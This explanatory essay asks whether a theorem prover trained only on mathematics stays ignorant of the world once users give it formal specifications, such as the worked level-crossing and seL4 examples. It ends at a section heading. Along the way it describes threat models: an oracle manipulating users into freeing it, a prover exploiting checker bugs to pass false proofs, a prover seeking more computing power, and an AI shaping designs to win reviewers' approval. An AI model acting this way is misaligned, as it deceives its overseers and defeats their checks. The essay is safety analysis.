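# What formal specifications tell a mathematics-only AI about the world

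## Why keep a theorem prover ignorant of the world?

A theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Several people in AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, have suggested building an extremely capable system of roughly this kind and keeping it ignorant of everything else. It would know about numbers, sets and functions, but not that it runs on a computer, that the computer is in a building, or that people read what it writes. They hope that a system with no idea of people or machines would be unable to deceive people or misuse machines. It would still be very useful, because proofs have uses well outside pure mathematics. Engineers, for example, use them to establish that a chip design or a piece of critical software behaves as intended.

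Those engineering uses complicate the safety argument. A user who wants a proof about a chip has to describe the chip to the prover in formal language, which gives the prover information about the world. Whether the argument still holds depends on why the prover was kept ignorant.

### Statements, proofs and proof checkers

A formal statement is a sentence in a language so exact that a program can process it without any grasp of its subject. "3 is odd" becomes one as soon as someone fixes the meaning of "odd": a whole number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. The formal statement is then

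$$\exists k,\; 3 = 2k + 1$$

where the symbol ∃ means "there exists". A formal proof is a complete derivation of the statement, in the same exact language. Here it needs only two things, a value for k (namely 1) and the calculation 2·1 + 1 = 3. A proof checker is a small program that mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Given this proof, it puts 1 in place of k, works out both sides and accepts. The example comes from *Lean*, an introduction by Leonardo de Moura to the proof software of that name, and de Moura includes the failing version too: offer 2 as the value of k and the checker rejects the proof at once, since 2·2 + 1 is 5.

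A slightly harder theorem from the same introduction is that the square of an odd number is odd. If n = 2k + 1, the proof has to supply a value that does for n² what k does for n. The value 2k² + 2k works, because

$$(2k+1)^2 = 2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1.$$

A person or program has to find the expression 2k² + 2k, but checking it takes only school algebra. However clever or opaque the search for a proof is, the check stays simple, and every proposal to rely on an AI prover depends on this asymmetry.

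De Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it is the most widely adopted software of its type. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, and lecture notes from MIT treat it as the only component that users must trust. They class everything else, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course page, presents a complete checker for teaching in 234 lines. Proof checking is attractive for AI safety because, as *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out, people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that produced it is aligned, meaning that its goals match those of its makers.

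That guarantee has two limits. The first is that a checker confirms a proof of the statement as written, and the statement may not mean what its author thinks. Lean's reference manual recommends its strictest procedure for proofs that may be malicious, among which it counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool then builds the candidate proof in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. Even then, the manual lists human error in the statement among the remaining risks.

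The second limit is that checkers are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two serious bugs within a week, either of which could lead the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, according to Lean's release notes of July 22, 2026. Only the second affected the strict procedure, according to the release notes of July 28, 2026. The usual defence is to run several independently written kernels and look for disagreement, which exposes bugs that no single kernel would catch, according to a Lean presentation of June 2026. This defence helped only partly here, because one independent kernel did not share the second bug but had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both.

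### What "mathematics-only" means

A mathematics-only prover is an AI system built or trained to find formal proofs and meant to have no knowledge of the physical or social world. World knowledge here means information that distinguishes the actual physical and social world from other possible ones, such as the fact that commuters dislike changing trains or that a certain checker runs on a certain type of processor. Mathematical knowledge does not count, because a fact such as (2k + 1)² being odd is true in every possible world and so tells a system nothing about ours in particular.

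A general model that happens to be good at mathematics is a different thing, even if its proofs are identical line for line. GPT-5.6 Sol can work on mathematics, and it also helped someone find a hole in the software that checks mathematics. It could do both because it has knowledge of algebra and knowledge of real programs in the same model. A true mathematics-only prover would have no notion that a checking program existed, let alone that it had flaws. (How nearly any existing prover fits the definition depends on its training data.)

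A prover's ignorance of the world could still matter even though the checker gives the same verdict on both systems' proofs, because the checker certifies only the proof, not the rest of the prover's behaviour. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the prover picks one. It also determines, in effect, which problems it fails on. A system that understood its readers could in principle use that freedom to influence them while sending only correct proofs. One more restrictive design, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle (named after the standard axioms of set theory), discards the proof and passes on only the checker's yes or no. The more common suggestion is to let the proofs through and rely on the prover knowing too little about people to influence them. This suggestion rests on the ignorance rationale, the claim that a prover is safer because it lacks world knowledge.

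### Oracles that know one subject

The rationale has a predecessor in the idea of an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions and so affects the world only through the person asking. That person is the weak point. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, repeat a warning from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that a superintelligent oracle could work out each user's weaknesses and find the argument that would persuade them to set it free. Sarma and Hay also list the standard countermeasures, which are to isolate the machine physically, restrict it to yes-or-no answers, or reset it after every question so that it cannot pursue a long-term plan. These measures all try to contain a system that already understands the people around it.

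Sarma and Hay instead consider domain-specific oracles, modules that answer questions in a single field, particularly "math oracles". They would build these by joining theorem provers to computer algebra systems, the programs that solve equations and compute integrals. They are mostly concerned with reliability. A computer algebra system will give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is right except at n = −1, where the formula divides by zero and the correct answer is ln x. A proof checker would not accept a formal proof that left out this case, which is one reason they want to include theorem provers.

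Their case for safety is more modest than the ignorance rationale. They argue that flaws in a math oracle are not risky in themselves, as long as people use it only for mathematics. But they warn that if the same module were put inside a larger and more general AI system, that system could exploit the flaws, for example to give users answers that are hard to verify and that serve some plan of its own. A narrow component is therefore safe only if the system around it is also safe, and this would apply to an ignorant prover that takes its questions from a knowledgeable AI.

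### The case against modelling people

The fullest argument for ignorance concerns knowledge of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) ask the field to put more effort into advanced AI that works without human models. A human model here is any representation an AI system has of how people think, judge or behave. Most approaches to safety depend on such models because they try to have the system learn what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant think relying on human models has drawbacks that researchers overlook.

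Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a city that asks an advanced AI to design its mass transit system. The engineers are fairly confident in the AI but not certain, so they first run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the city should go ahead depends on whether the AI models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably is good, since the AI could aim for their approval only by designing well. If it does, the design may look good because the AI knows what reviewers like.

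Some arithmetic (with invented numbers) shows how much this can matter. Let p be the probability that the AI's design is good, let q be the probability that a bad design from this AI gets past the reviewers, and suppose every good design passes. Then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose p = 0.6. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers' blind spots, q might be 0.04, and a design that passes is good with probability 0.97. But if an equally skilled AI's bad designs all happen to be ones that reviewers like, then q = 1, and the probability after the review is still 0.6.

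This is what Kumar and Garrabrant mean by an independent audit. They say that human modelling raises the mutual information (a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another) between the AI's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to test them. They compare it to a student who scores well on an exam by revising from past papers, without knowing the material. They also admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. If the engineers reject a bad design, adjust the AI and try again, the process favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. They expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from an AI that optimises directly against a model of its reviewers, which seems right, though they offer no measurement.

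The transit argument applies to a prover less than one might think, at least for the correctness of proofs, because a program checks them. Knowing how that program works would help a prover get a false proof past it, while knowing human psychology would not. An independent audit therefore requires the prover to be ignorant of whatever does the auditing, which includes the checker's code as well as the users' minds. People must still judge what the checker cannot, above all whether a formal statement captures what its author meant.

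Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that if the theory behind an AI system is sound but a bug in the implementation makes it pursue some objective without limit, it would be better for that objective to concern something abstract like puzzles than something close to human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign makes the system minimise its objective by mistake. Minimising an encoding of what people value could produce something far worse than minimising the number of puzzles solved. Accurately encoded values also give outsiders something to threaten. Finally, they argue that a system with good psychological models is only a small change away from one that uses them for manipulation, since a model that predicts what people want also predicts which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook.

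Bugs in an ignorant system can still do harm. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that, whatever the chance of a catastrophe, ignorance makes the very worst outcomes less likely, because those depend on information about people. They also link two other risks to simulating something human-like. The simulation might itself be able to suffer, or it might contain agents with goals of their own. They think the added risk from such agents is small, and they say explicitly that they do not intend their arguments to be decisive.

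### STEM AI and the sandbox

An AI could know nothing about people and still know a good deal about computers, electricity and its own hardware. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called "STEM AI" that tries to keep a model ignorant of more than psychology. Developers train the model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what goes on inside a trained model, to make sure that it is not thinking about anything outside its sandbox. "Sandbox" here means a limit on subject matter, whereas in the Lean procedure it meant a sealed part of a computer. The inspection is important because it lets developers check whether the model is as ignorant as its restricted training data would lead them to expect.

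Hubinger evaluates every proposal on the same four questions. One is outer alignment: whether people would like the result if the model pursued its training objective. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test because, in the limit, the best problem-solvers would have convergent instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any task and would put them at odds with people. A prover with the goal of proving more theorems would benefit from more computers, but it could only seek them if it learned that computers exist.

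Safety therefore depends mainly on inner alignment, which asks whether training yields a model that pursues the objective the developers set. The hope is that a model that never considers anything outside its subject will never reach the harmful behaviour. Hubinger finds the sandbox condition insufficient even if the tools can enforce it, because a model that thinks only about its permitted problems could still create other models that think about other things. He suggests that developers could either try to prevent the model from doing any internal search towards goals or require all such search to be myopic, so that the model judges an output by a fixed standard and ignores its consequences. He hopes that the absence of human models makes either condition easier to enforce, since modelling agents may push a system towards becoming an agent itself.

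The other two questions concern whether anyone would build it. Hubinger left open the question of training competitiveness, or how hard such a system is to train compared with other AI. In 2020 machine learning had made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he could not say how it would scale. He is also unsure about performance competitiveness, or whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Confining it to technical problems could limit it severely, yet solving purely technical problems like protein folding or nanotechnology might bring enormous economic benefits. He is more pessimistic about using it to help align the next advanced AI. It could not help with that, because its safety depends on never thinking about people or about how to align an AI with them. It could even make matters worse by speeding up technology in general without advancing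 alignment.

A mathematics-only prover is a stricter version of STEM AI, with the science and engineering taken out. It should know less about the world, but it should also be less useful, since Hubinger's examples of valuable problems, proteins and nanotechnology, both depend on how atoms behave in the world.

### Which dangers does ignorance address?

Someone once asked on an AI safety forum, on behalf of a member of a separate online chat group, how an AI could be dangerous if it only takes a formal statement and returns a machine-readable proof. The post included four possible answers, which are the first four rows below, and the people who replied added others. The right-hand column is an assessment of each danger against the definition of world knowledge given above.

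| Danger | Does it depend on world knowledge inside the prover? |
|---|---|
| The prover finds bugs in the checker instead of solving problems | Not necessarily. Trial and error in training could turn up a bad proof that passes. Knowing the checker's code would make this much easier. |
| People use the proofs for harm, such as breaking encryption | No. The people bring the knowledge. |
| The prover learns about the outside world and shapes its outputs to get more computing power or easier questions | Yes, entirely. |
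| A modified version of the system is dangerous | It depends on the modification. Training on ordinary text would add world knowledge. |
| Answers to questions about fundamental physics make terrible weapons easy to build | No, although the questions would themselves teach the prover some physics. |
| Training leaves the prover with preferences that extend to the real world | Not for having the preferences. Acting on them effectively requires it. |
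| People rely on proofs too long or too numerous to verify, and one is wrong | No. |

The asker did not count the first two dangers as unfriendliness on the AI's part, which seems sensible. Keeping the AI ignorant does not prevent people from misusing it or giving up on checking. It is meant to block the danger in the third row and the consequences of the one in the sixth. The asker also remarked that such an AI would need no non-mathematical training data, which should make the third danger less likely. One reply warned that if information about the world leaks in anyway, a capable system may find creative ways to exploit hardware, software and users.

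### The jobs that ignorance has to do

The arguments so far ask ignorance to do four separate jobs, and each needs the prover to be ignorant of something slightly different.

1. Ignorance should prevent the manipulation of people. A prover with no human model cannot work out which proof, or which failure to find one, would lead its users to do something. This job needs ignorance of how people think and react.
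2. It should prevent plans to act outside the task. A prover that has never heard of computers, networks or electricity cannot plan to acquire them, even if they would help it find proofs. Ignorance of psychology is not enough here.
3. It should keep audits independent. Passing a review is good evidence only if the prover's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's blind spots. The prover must therefore know nothing about the reviewer, whether that is a person or a checking program.
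4. It should make failures milder. If the system goes wrong, the error should concern abstract objects, with no information about human values for it to twist. This job needs ignorance of what people care about.

A single piece of information can defeat one of these purposes without affecting the others. If a prover learned the layout of a processor, that would be a concern under the second and possibly the third, but it would not make the prover better at flattery.

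Kumar and Garrabrant use theorem proving as an example of a task that is well specified and independent of people, and then ask how anyone would turn a solution to it into a better future. They conclude that somebody has to convert useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones without help from an AI that models people, and they doubt that the conversion can be complete. Even puzzles, they note, contain some information about their designers, and more if the designers tuned them to encode problems that people care about.

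For a mathematics-only prover, the conversion produces a specification, which is everything formal that the user supplies with a task: the assumptions, the description of the system and the property to prove. A specification for a theorem about prime numbers need not mention anything outside arithmetic, but specifications for useful tasks describe the world. To ask for a proof that a transit design meets a city's needs, someone would have to write formulas for how many people travel, how long they will wait and how far they will walk. Those formulas would give the prover information about people, which it was supposed not to have.

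## What a theorem about a real system has to assume

A user who wants to keep the prover ignorant of the world might try to leave such formulas out and describe only the machine, say the software that dispatches the trains, without mentioning passengers or streets. That description is enough to settle some questions, such as whether the software ever sends one train to two platforms, but not most of the questions people care about, because those concern what happens outside the machine.

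### Why describing the machine is not enough

Software engineers have studied this gap for decades because it lies behind many expensive failures. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates two kinds of failure. In the first, the program is wrong, as it was in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In the second, the hardware works and the software does what its designers specified, but the result is not what anyone wanted, often because the designers were mistaken about the system's surroundings. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson sees good reason to think that most failures of critical systems have causes other than programming errors in the narrow sense.

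Jackson's standard example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop level with the floor, but the computer can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor. Where the car stops also depends on facts about the equipment, and Jackson lists some. Each floor's sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. Once the motor is off, a rising car travels another 8 inches. So a controller that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on leaves a rising car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is fine. If the car coasted for 20 inches instead, the same controller, even running perfectly, would stop it almost a foot above the floor.

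Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson turned this observation into a general account in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Jackson had already devoted a keynote lecture in 1995 to how a machine fits into the world, as University of Washington's *Today you've already seen*, a course slide, records. Their account has three parts:

- The requirement, R, is the formula for what people want to be true in the world once the system is in place (the car stops level with the floor).
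- The system description, S, covers how the machine behaves (it cuts the motor when the sensor comes on).
- The domain assumptions, K, cover how the surroundings behave whatever the machine does (the car coasts for 8 inches).

University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page with definitions taken from the 1997 paper, distinguishes K from the other two by grammatical mood. K is indicative, because it describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. R and S are optative, meaning that they express wishes. (Zave and Jackson call S alone "the specification". The specification that a prover receives is larger, since it includes K and R.)

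The engineers have finished their work, on this account, when they can show that

$$K, S \vdash R.$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the formula on its right can be proved from the formulas on its left. Jackson stresses that R must follow from the other two "with no further knowledge of the environment". He wrote this for human engineers, who are tempted to fill gaps with common sense. A mathematics-only prover has no common sense to draw on, so it cannot avoid this condition.

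### Why K cannot be empty

If R does not follow from S alone, there is a possible situation in which the machine behaves exactly as S describes and R is still false, such as the lift whose car coasts for 20 inches. Suppose R does follow from S and K together. A correct proof never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so K must be false in that situation. K therefore rules out at least one way the world could have been, and if K is true, it is world knowledge.

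The argument also gives a minimum for what K has to contain. If K and S together prove R, then K alone proves "if the machine behaves as in S, then R". Users can choose vaguer assumptions or express them in unfamiliar terms, but any assumptions that prove R together with S will include at least that much about the surroundings.

A theorem of number theory, such as the one about odd squares, needs no K, because it follows from definitions and the rules of algebra alone. Some engineering questions also need no K. If R concerns only the machine, S may be enough, as with a proof that a lift controller never commands "up" and "down" at the same moment, but S still describes a device that exists. The boundary between the machine and its environment also depends on the project. Jackson points out that for the developers of an operating system's kernel (its innermost part), the environment includes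 the other programs that will run on the same computer. A proof that the kernel serves those programs properly may need assumptions about them.

A more capable prover also can't make up for a missing K. Jackson imagines a lift customer who wants a request cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to write as a formula, but ordinary lifts can't detect which passenger pressed which button or who has left. Unless the customer changes the lift, no controller can satisfy the formula, and there is no valid proof that one does.

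### A level crossing, line by line

A small example shows how much a proof may have to assume about the world. A road crosses a railway line. A sensor beside the track detects approaching trains, and a controller then orders a gate to close across the road. The gate must be shut at least 20 seconds before a train arrives.

Let x(t) be the position of the front of the train at time t, in metres along the track, with time in seconds. Let d be the moment when the sensor signals, c the moment when the controller sends the command, g the moment when the gate is fully shut and a the moment when the train reaches the crossing. The specification is then:

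| Label | Formula | What the engineers mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | x(t) − x(s) ≤ 40(t − s) whenever s ≤ t | Trains travel at most 40 m/s. |
| K2 | x(a) − x(d) = 1400 | The sensor signals when the train is 1,400 m from the crossing. |
| K3 | d ≤ a | The train reaches the sensor before it reaches the crossing. |
| K4 | g ≤ c + 12 | The gate closes within 12 s of the command. |
| S | c ≤ d + 1 | The controller reacts within 1 s. |
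| R | g ≤ a − 20 | The gate is shut at least 20 s before the train arrives. |

The proof is short. By K3, d comes before a, so K1 applies to the journey between them, and with K2 it gives 1400 ≤ 40(a − d). The train therefore needs at least 35 seconds. K4 and S together give g ≤ d + 13, so the gate is shut at most 13 seconds after the signal. Putting the two together,

$$g \;\le\; d + 13 \;\le\; (a - 35) + 13 \;=\; a - 22.$$

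The gate is shut at least 22 seconds before the train arrives, which is 2 seconds better than R demands.

Deleting any line on the left of the ⊢ makes R unprovable. To show this for a given line, it is enough to find one situation that satisfies the remaining lines but violates R, because a valid proof would rule out any such situation.

| Line deleted | A situation that the other lines allow | Result |
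|---|---|---|
| K1 | A train at 50 m/s covers the 1,400 m in 28 s. | The gate is shut only 15 s before it arrives. |
| K2 | The sensor is 1,000 m away, so the train needs 25 s. | 12 s |
| K3 | A train comes from the other direction and reaches the crossing first, then the sensor. | The gate shuts after the train has arrived. |
| K4 | The gate takes 20 s to close. | 14 s |
| S | The controller takes 10 s to react. | 13 s |

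K3 is the line a human author would be most likely to forget, because everyone who pictures the scene knows which way the train is going and doesn't think of it as an assumption. Without K3, the formulas also fit a train coming the other way. Human proofs about real things depend on many such facts, and each time the prover fails for lack of one, the user has to add it to K.

The spare 2 seconds leave some room to loosen the numbers. The proof still works if K1 allows any speed up to 42.4 m/s, or if K4 allows 14 seconds for the gate. A user could also replace K1, K2 and K3 with the single formula a − d ≥ 35, which a later section explores. With either change, the user still has to give the prover some limit on how quickly the train arrives.

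R also doesn't require the gate to stay shut, only to be shut 20 seconds before the train arrives. To show that it stays shut, the user would need to add a line to S (the controller does not order the gate to open until the train has passed) and a line to K (the gate does not open on its own). To account for people driving around the gate, K would need further assumptions about drivers.

### Facts about the surroundings inside S and R

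A worked example in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) suggests that the other two parts contain world knowledge too, not just K. A zoo has a coin-operated turnstile, and the developers must write software to lock and unlock it. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments, and wants people who have paid to be able to get in.

The assumptions about the turnstile are that visitors have to push the barrier before they can enter, that no one else can push it until they have entered, and that no one can push it while it is properly locked. A hydraulic damper slows the barrier, so at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next visitor can push. Two pushes are therefore at least 760 milliseconds apart. From this Jackson and Zave derive a line of S that requires the machine to lock the barrier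 within 760 milliseconds of the last paid-for visitor's push. The machine need not lock it at once, and they prefer one that waits a little, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

Even on its own, S contains the number 760, which comes from the damper. R contains traces of the surroundings too. The simplest rule for a turnstile would make coins and entries alternate, but Jackson and Zave require only that entries never outnumber coins, because strict alternation would be a nuisance for teachers who bring groups of children. The inequality therefore reflects the existence of school trips, though a reader would need to know a good deal about people to work that out.

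The paper writes out the final claim in full, with three assumptions and five lines of system description on the left of the ⊢ and both customer requirements on the right, but it describes its derivation as too informal to count as a proof. The system is tiny, and a fully formal version would need more lines.

### The prover sees only symbols

A defender of the mathematics-only prover can reasonably reply that the prover never receives the right-hand column of the level-crossing specification. It gets the symbols x, d, c, g and a, and some inequalities between them that contain no reference to a train.

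The same formulas fit quite different situations. A printing works might run a 1,400-metre roll of paper through a press at up to 40 metres a minute. When the run starts, a controller switches on a glue heater within 1 minute. The heater needs at most 12 minutes, and the binders want the glue hot at least 20 minutes before the roll runs out. If x is the length of paper printed so far, the other letters stand for the corresponding moments, and time is counted in minutes instead of seconds, then every line of the specification is true again and the proof is identical. The formulas fit any race between two processes with these numbers, so a prover that has found the proof may seem to have learned nothing about railways.

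The mathematician David Hilbert took this view of axioms in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* quotes his 1899 letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, which describes a theory as only a scaffolding of concepts and the relations between them. Hilbert writes that the "points" in his geometry can be any things at all, even love, law and a chimney-sweep. He adds that if the axioms hold of those things, so does Pythagoras' theorem, and that every theory applies to infinitely many systems. If Hilbert is right, a level crossing is only one of infinitely many systems that a specification written for it could describe.

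Jackson's own work partly supports the objection. He insists that engineers write a designation for every basic term, which is an informal rule for recognising what the term stands for. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, still cites Zave and Jackson for their warning against vague or abstract terms. No formula can replace a designation. Jackson illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was required to show "shut" exactly when the valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. The formula would look the same in both cases, and only a designation could have distinguished the valve from the current. Jackson concludes that a description without an interpretation is "literally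 meaningless" and that requirements engineering is not a branch of pure mathematics. The defender can agree, and add that the prover does only the mathematical part of requirements engineering.

The objection also has a logical version. The prover does not have to believe K, because the user could ask for a proof of the single statement "if K and S, then R". When K is complete, that statement is a truth of logic. It holds in every possible world, including those where trains travel at 90 m/s, just as the theorem about odd squares does. The defender is right about this too. The argument that K cannot be empty shows that K has content when read as a claim about the world, but not that the prover has to take it as one. A prover could still learn something from the fact that somebody asked for this theorem and not another, but what people's choice of problems reveals about them is a separate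 source of information.

### Newman's objection

An argument by the mathematician Max Newman makes Hilbert's point much sharper. His 1928 paper, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replies to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know nothing about the external world except its structure. Newman compares such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

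"Structure" has an exact meaning here. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. This is because the people and dots can be paired off so that two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. The structure is the same even though a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone.

Suppose Anna knows Ben, Ben knows Carl, Carl knows Dora, Dora knows Anna, and the other pairs are strangers. These four people form a ring, and describing it this way tells us who knows whom. Now suppose someone says only that four teacups form a ring under some relation. If we number the cups, one such relation holds between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 1, and no other pair. In Russell's logic, any such set of pairs is a relation, so this one exists as long as the cups do. The same claim is true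 of any four objects, so it tells us only that there are at least four cups.

Newman applies this to Russell. If we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know nothing beyond logic except how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* restates the argument and explains that this is awkward because knowledge of the external world ought to need discovery, and Russell's view would leave only the number of things to discover.

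Philosophers standardly remove the names from a theory by replacing each one with a variable and claiming only that some things satisfy the result. This claim is called a Ramsey sentence. For the level crossing, it says that there exist a function x and numbers d, a, c and g for which K1 to K4 and S are all true. School arithmetic is enough to prove this, since every line holds when x(t) = 40t, d = 0, a = 35, c = 1 and g = 13. The prover cannot even learn from this form of the specification how many things there are, because numbers and a function on them are enough to satisfy it.

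Newman's result would strongly support the ignorance rationale if it described what a prover receives. That is open to doubt, because the result can be read in two ways, as *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* points out. On one reading, we know the Ramsey sentence, which reduces to a claim about how many things there are. On the other, we know the structure itself. We then know how the objects are related, which is far from trivial, but not which objects they are.

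An underground railway illustrates the difference. The statement "There is some way to connect these 30 stations so that they form such-and-such a network" is empty. The actual map, even with the station names erased, shows how the real tracks connect the real stations. A specification is more like the erased map, because the user started with a real crossing and wrote down how its parts behave, rather than looking for any relation that would satisfy the formulas. If the prover treats the formulas as a record of something real, it has that thing's structure.

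### What narrows the interpretations down

Newman recognized a limit to his objection. He writes that a statement about structure is important when it concerns the structure set up by "a given, definite, relation". His objection therefore applies unless something fixes the relation for the reader. A formula alone never does, as Hilbert's chimney-sweep example shows, but several other things can narrow the possibilities.

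Constants are the simplest assumptions. Numbers have a fixed meaning in the prover's mathematics, so not every symbol in the specification is uninterpreted. The printing works fits the crossing's specification only because its numbers were invented to fit. Few real processes have a limit of 40 on one quantity, a distance of 1,400 to cover and a second process that takes 12. Changing the units hides some of this information but preserves the ratios. The slow process takes at least 35/13 times as long as the quick one, whether time is measured in seconds or minutes.

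Rich structure narrows the possibilities further, even without numbers. If the names are erased from an underground line with four stations in a ring, someone who knows the line can fit them back in eight ways, because the ring looks the same after any quarter turn or reflection. But if a network has one central station and three branches, of one, two and three further stations, there is exactly one way to put the names back, because no two of its seven stations occupy the same position in the pattern. Larger maps also tend to be distinctive as wholes. Thirty stations, with or without a direct line between each pair, can form more than 2³²⁷ different patterns. Real railways resemble one another far more than random patterns do, so this number exaggerates how easy it is to recognise one, but two large networks are still unlikely to match exactly by accident.

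When a user submits many specifications with shared symbols, each one limits how the others can be interpreted. Suppose the railway also wants a proof about emergency braking, and adds the assumption that once braking begins, the rate of change of x falls by at most 1 m/s every second. From 40 m/s, x then needs at least 40²/2 = 800 metres to stop. The first proof is unchanged, but the printing works is no longer a plausible reading, because a press does not run through another 800 metres of paper after someone stops it. Now x looks like the position of something heavy. A user who submits enough true formulas about a train can come close to revealing that it is one, without ever writing "train".

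These considerations help only a reader who has something to match the structure to. Someone who knows the rail network can name every station on the seven-station map, but someone who has never heard of railways sees only a pattern of dots. Jackson describes how readers do this matching when a description comes without designations. They start with a rough guess about each term, usually from its everyday meaning, then test the guess against each formula and adjust it when it doesn't fit, working on all the terms more or less at once. He regards this as a bad habit and complains that such readers cannot tell when a formula is false, because they change the interpretation instead. But the procedure seems quite good for discovering what a set of *true* formulas is about. If the user has kept words like "train" and "gate" as names in the file, they help with the first guesses.

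The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes related replies that philosophers have made to Newman on Russell's behalf. One keeps some words fixed and replaces the rest with variables. Melia and Saatsi suggest fixing the words that apply to both observable and unobservable things, such as "extended". Demopoulos answers that even with these words fixed, the rest of the theory adds only a claim about how many things there are. Another reply admits only relations that are natural or that make a causal difference, which would exclude an arbitrary list of pairs of teacups. Demopoulos objects that a theory can make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that understanding a theory doesn't depend on a prior belief in natural relations.

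This dispute matters less for the prover than for Russell. Russell needed to explain how our theories can be about one particular world, so a single unintended interpretation was a serious problem for him. An AI system trying to guess what its users are doing does not need certainty. It can treat the arbitrary relation on the teacups as possible and still guess that whoever asked for a proof has some kind of machine in mind. The safety question is whether the formulas make some guesses about the world more probable, and Newman's theorem does not rule that out.

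A prover can also sometimes do without an interpretation. If S describes a program in full, the prover may find an input that makes the program do something its designers never intended. The flaw is in the program's structure, so it exists whether the prover thinks of the program as a bank's software or as a pattern of symbols. To exploit the flaw on purpose, the prover would have to realise that the program exists and that something the prover outputs will reach it, but it could find the flaw without knowing either.

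So K does not automatically turn a mathematics-only prover into one that knows about trains, and the objection is correct to that extent. A prover that started with only mathematics and received the level-crossing formulas under meaningless names would have no way to connect them with railways. But the user still has to give the prover true constraints on how some part of the world behaves, and these become world knowledge to the extent that the prover can connect them with something. How often a capable system could do this is a question for experiments, which come later. It also depends on how much structure the user provides, and six lines about a gate provide far less than the formal description of a processor.

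## Reading hardware and protocol specifications for what they reveal

A formal model of a processor can be thousands of times as long as the level-crossing specification, and almost every line records a choice that somebody had a reason to make. To judge how much such a file reveals, a user can go through it formula by formula and ask what kind of world would lead someone to write each one. A line is evidence of a fact if people would be more likely to write it in a world where the fact holds than in one where it doesn't. For instance, the 20-second margin at the level crossing makes more sense in a world where something on the road could get hurt.

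The exercise should cover only the formulas, because the prover receives nothing else. Engineers also describe their assumptions in prose, and some of those assumptions never appear in the formal file.

### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the code is S, and K is a model of the machine underneath it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists everything the developers take on trust, which makes it possible to compare the prose assumptions with the formal ones.

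Some assumptions are clearly visible in the formal file. The kernel contains about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, and the proof assumes this code is correct. *Which code is verified?* explains that the whole proof fails unless everything the kernel's entry points call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. The file therefore shows, function by function, where the program stops and something outside it takes over.

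Other assumptions leave almost no trace in a formal model. The developers assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it runs within its operating conditions and that no cosmic ray flips a bit of memory. In the model, these assumptions can appear simply as memory that keeps each value until the program writes another. A prover given such a model does not learn about tampering, cosmic rays or devices that write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved.

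These omissions are possible only if the user accepts a weaker theorem. Engineers who want to prove that a memory system survives stray bit flips have to state a fault model, perhaps that at most one bit in each 64-bit word changes between checks. This assumption reveals that the surroundings are noisy, and roughly how noisy. For the proof to cover a device that writes directly to memory, they have to verify its driver, which requires describing the device.

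Klein (2009) listed among its original assumptions that the compiler, which translates the kernel's source code into machine code, is correct. On some architectures the developers no longer need to trust the compiler, because they verify its output. To do this, they had to describe more of the hardware, by giving their tools a formal account of what machine code does.

The developers also admit that one of their assumptions is false. Their proof that an application cannot learn another's secrets assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel. The model omits timing, among other things, so the proof does not cover a program that learns something from how long another one takes to run. Covering that case would require a description of how long operations take on a real machine.

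### A processor in 125,000 lines

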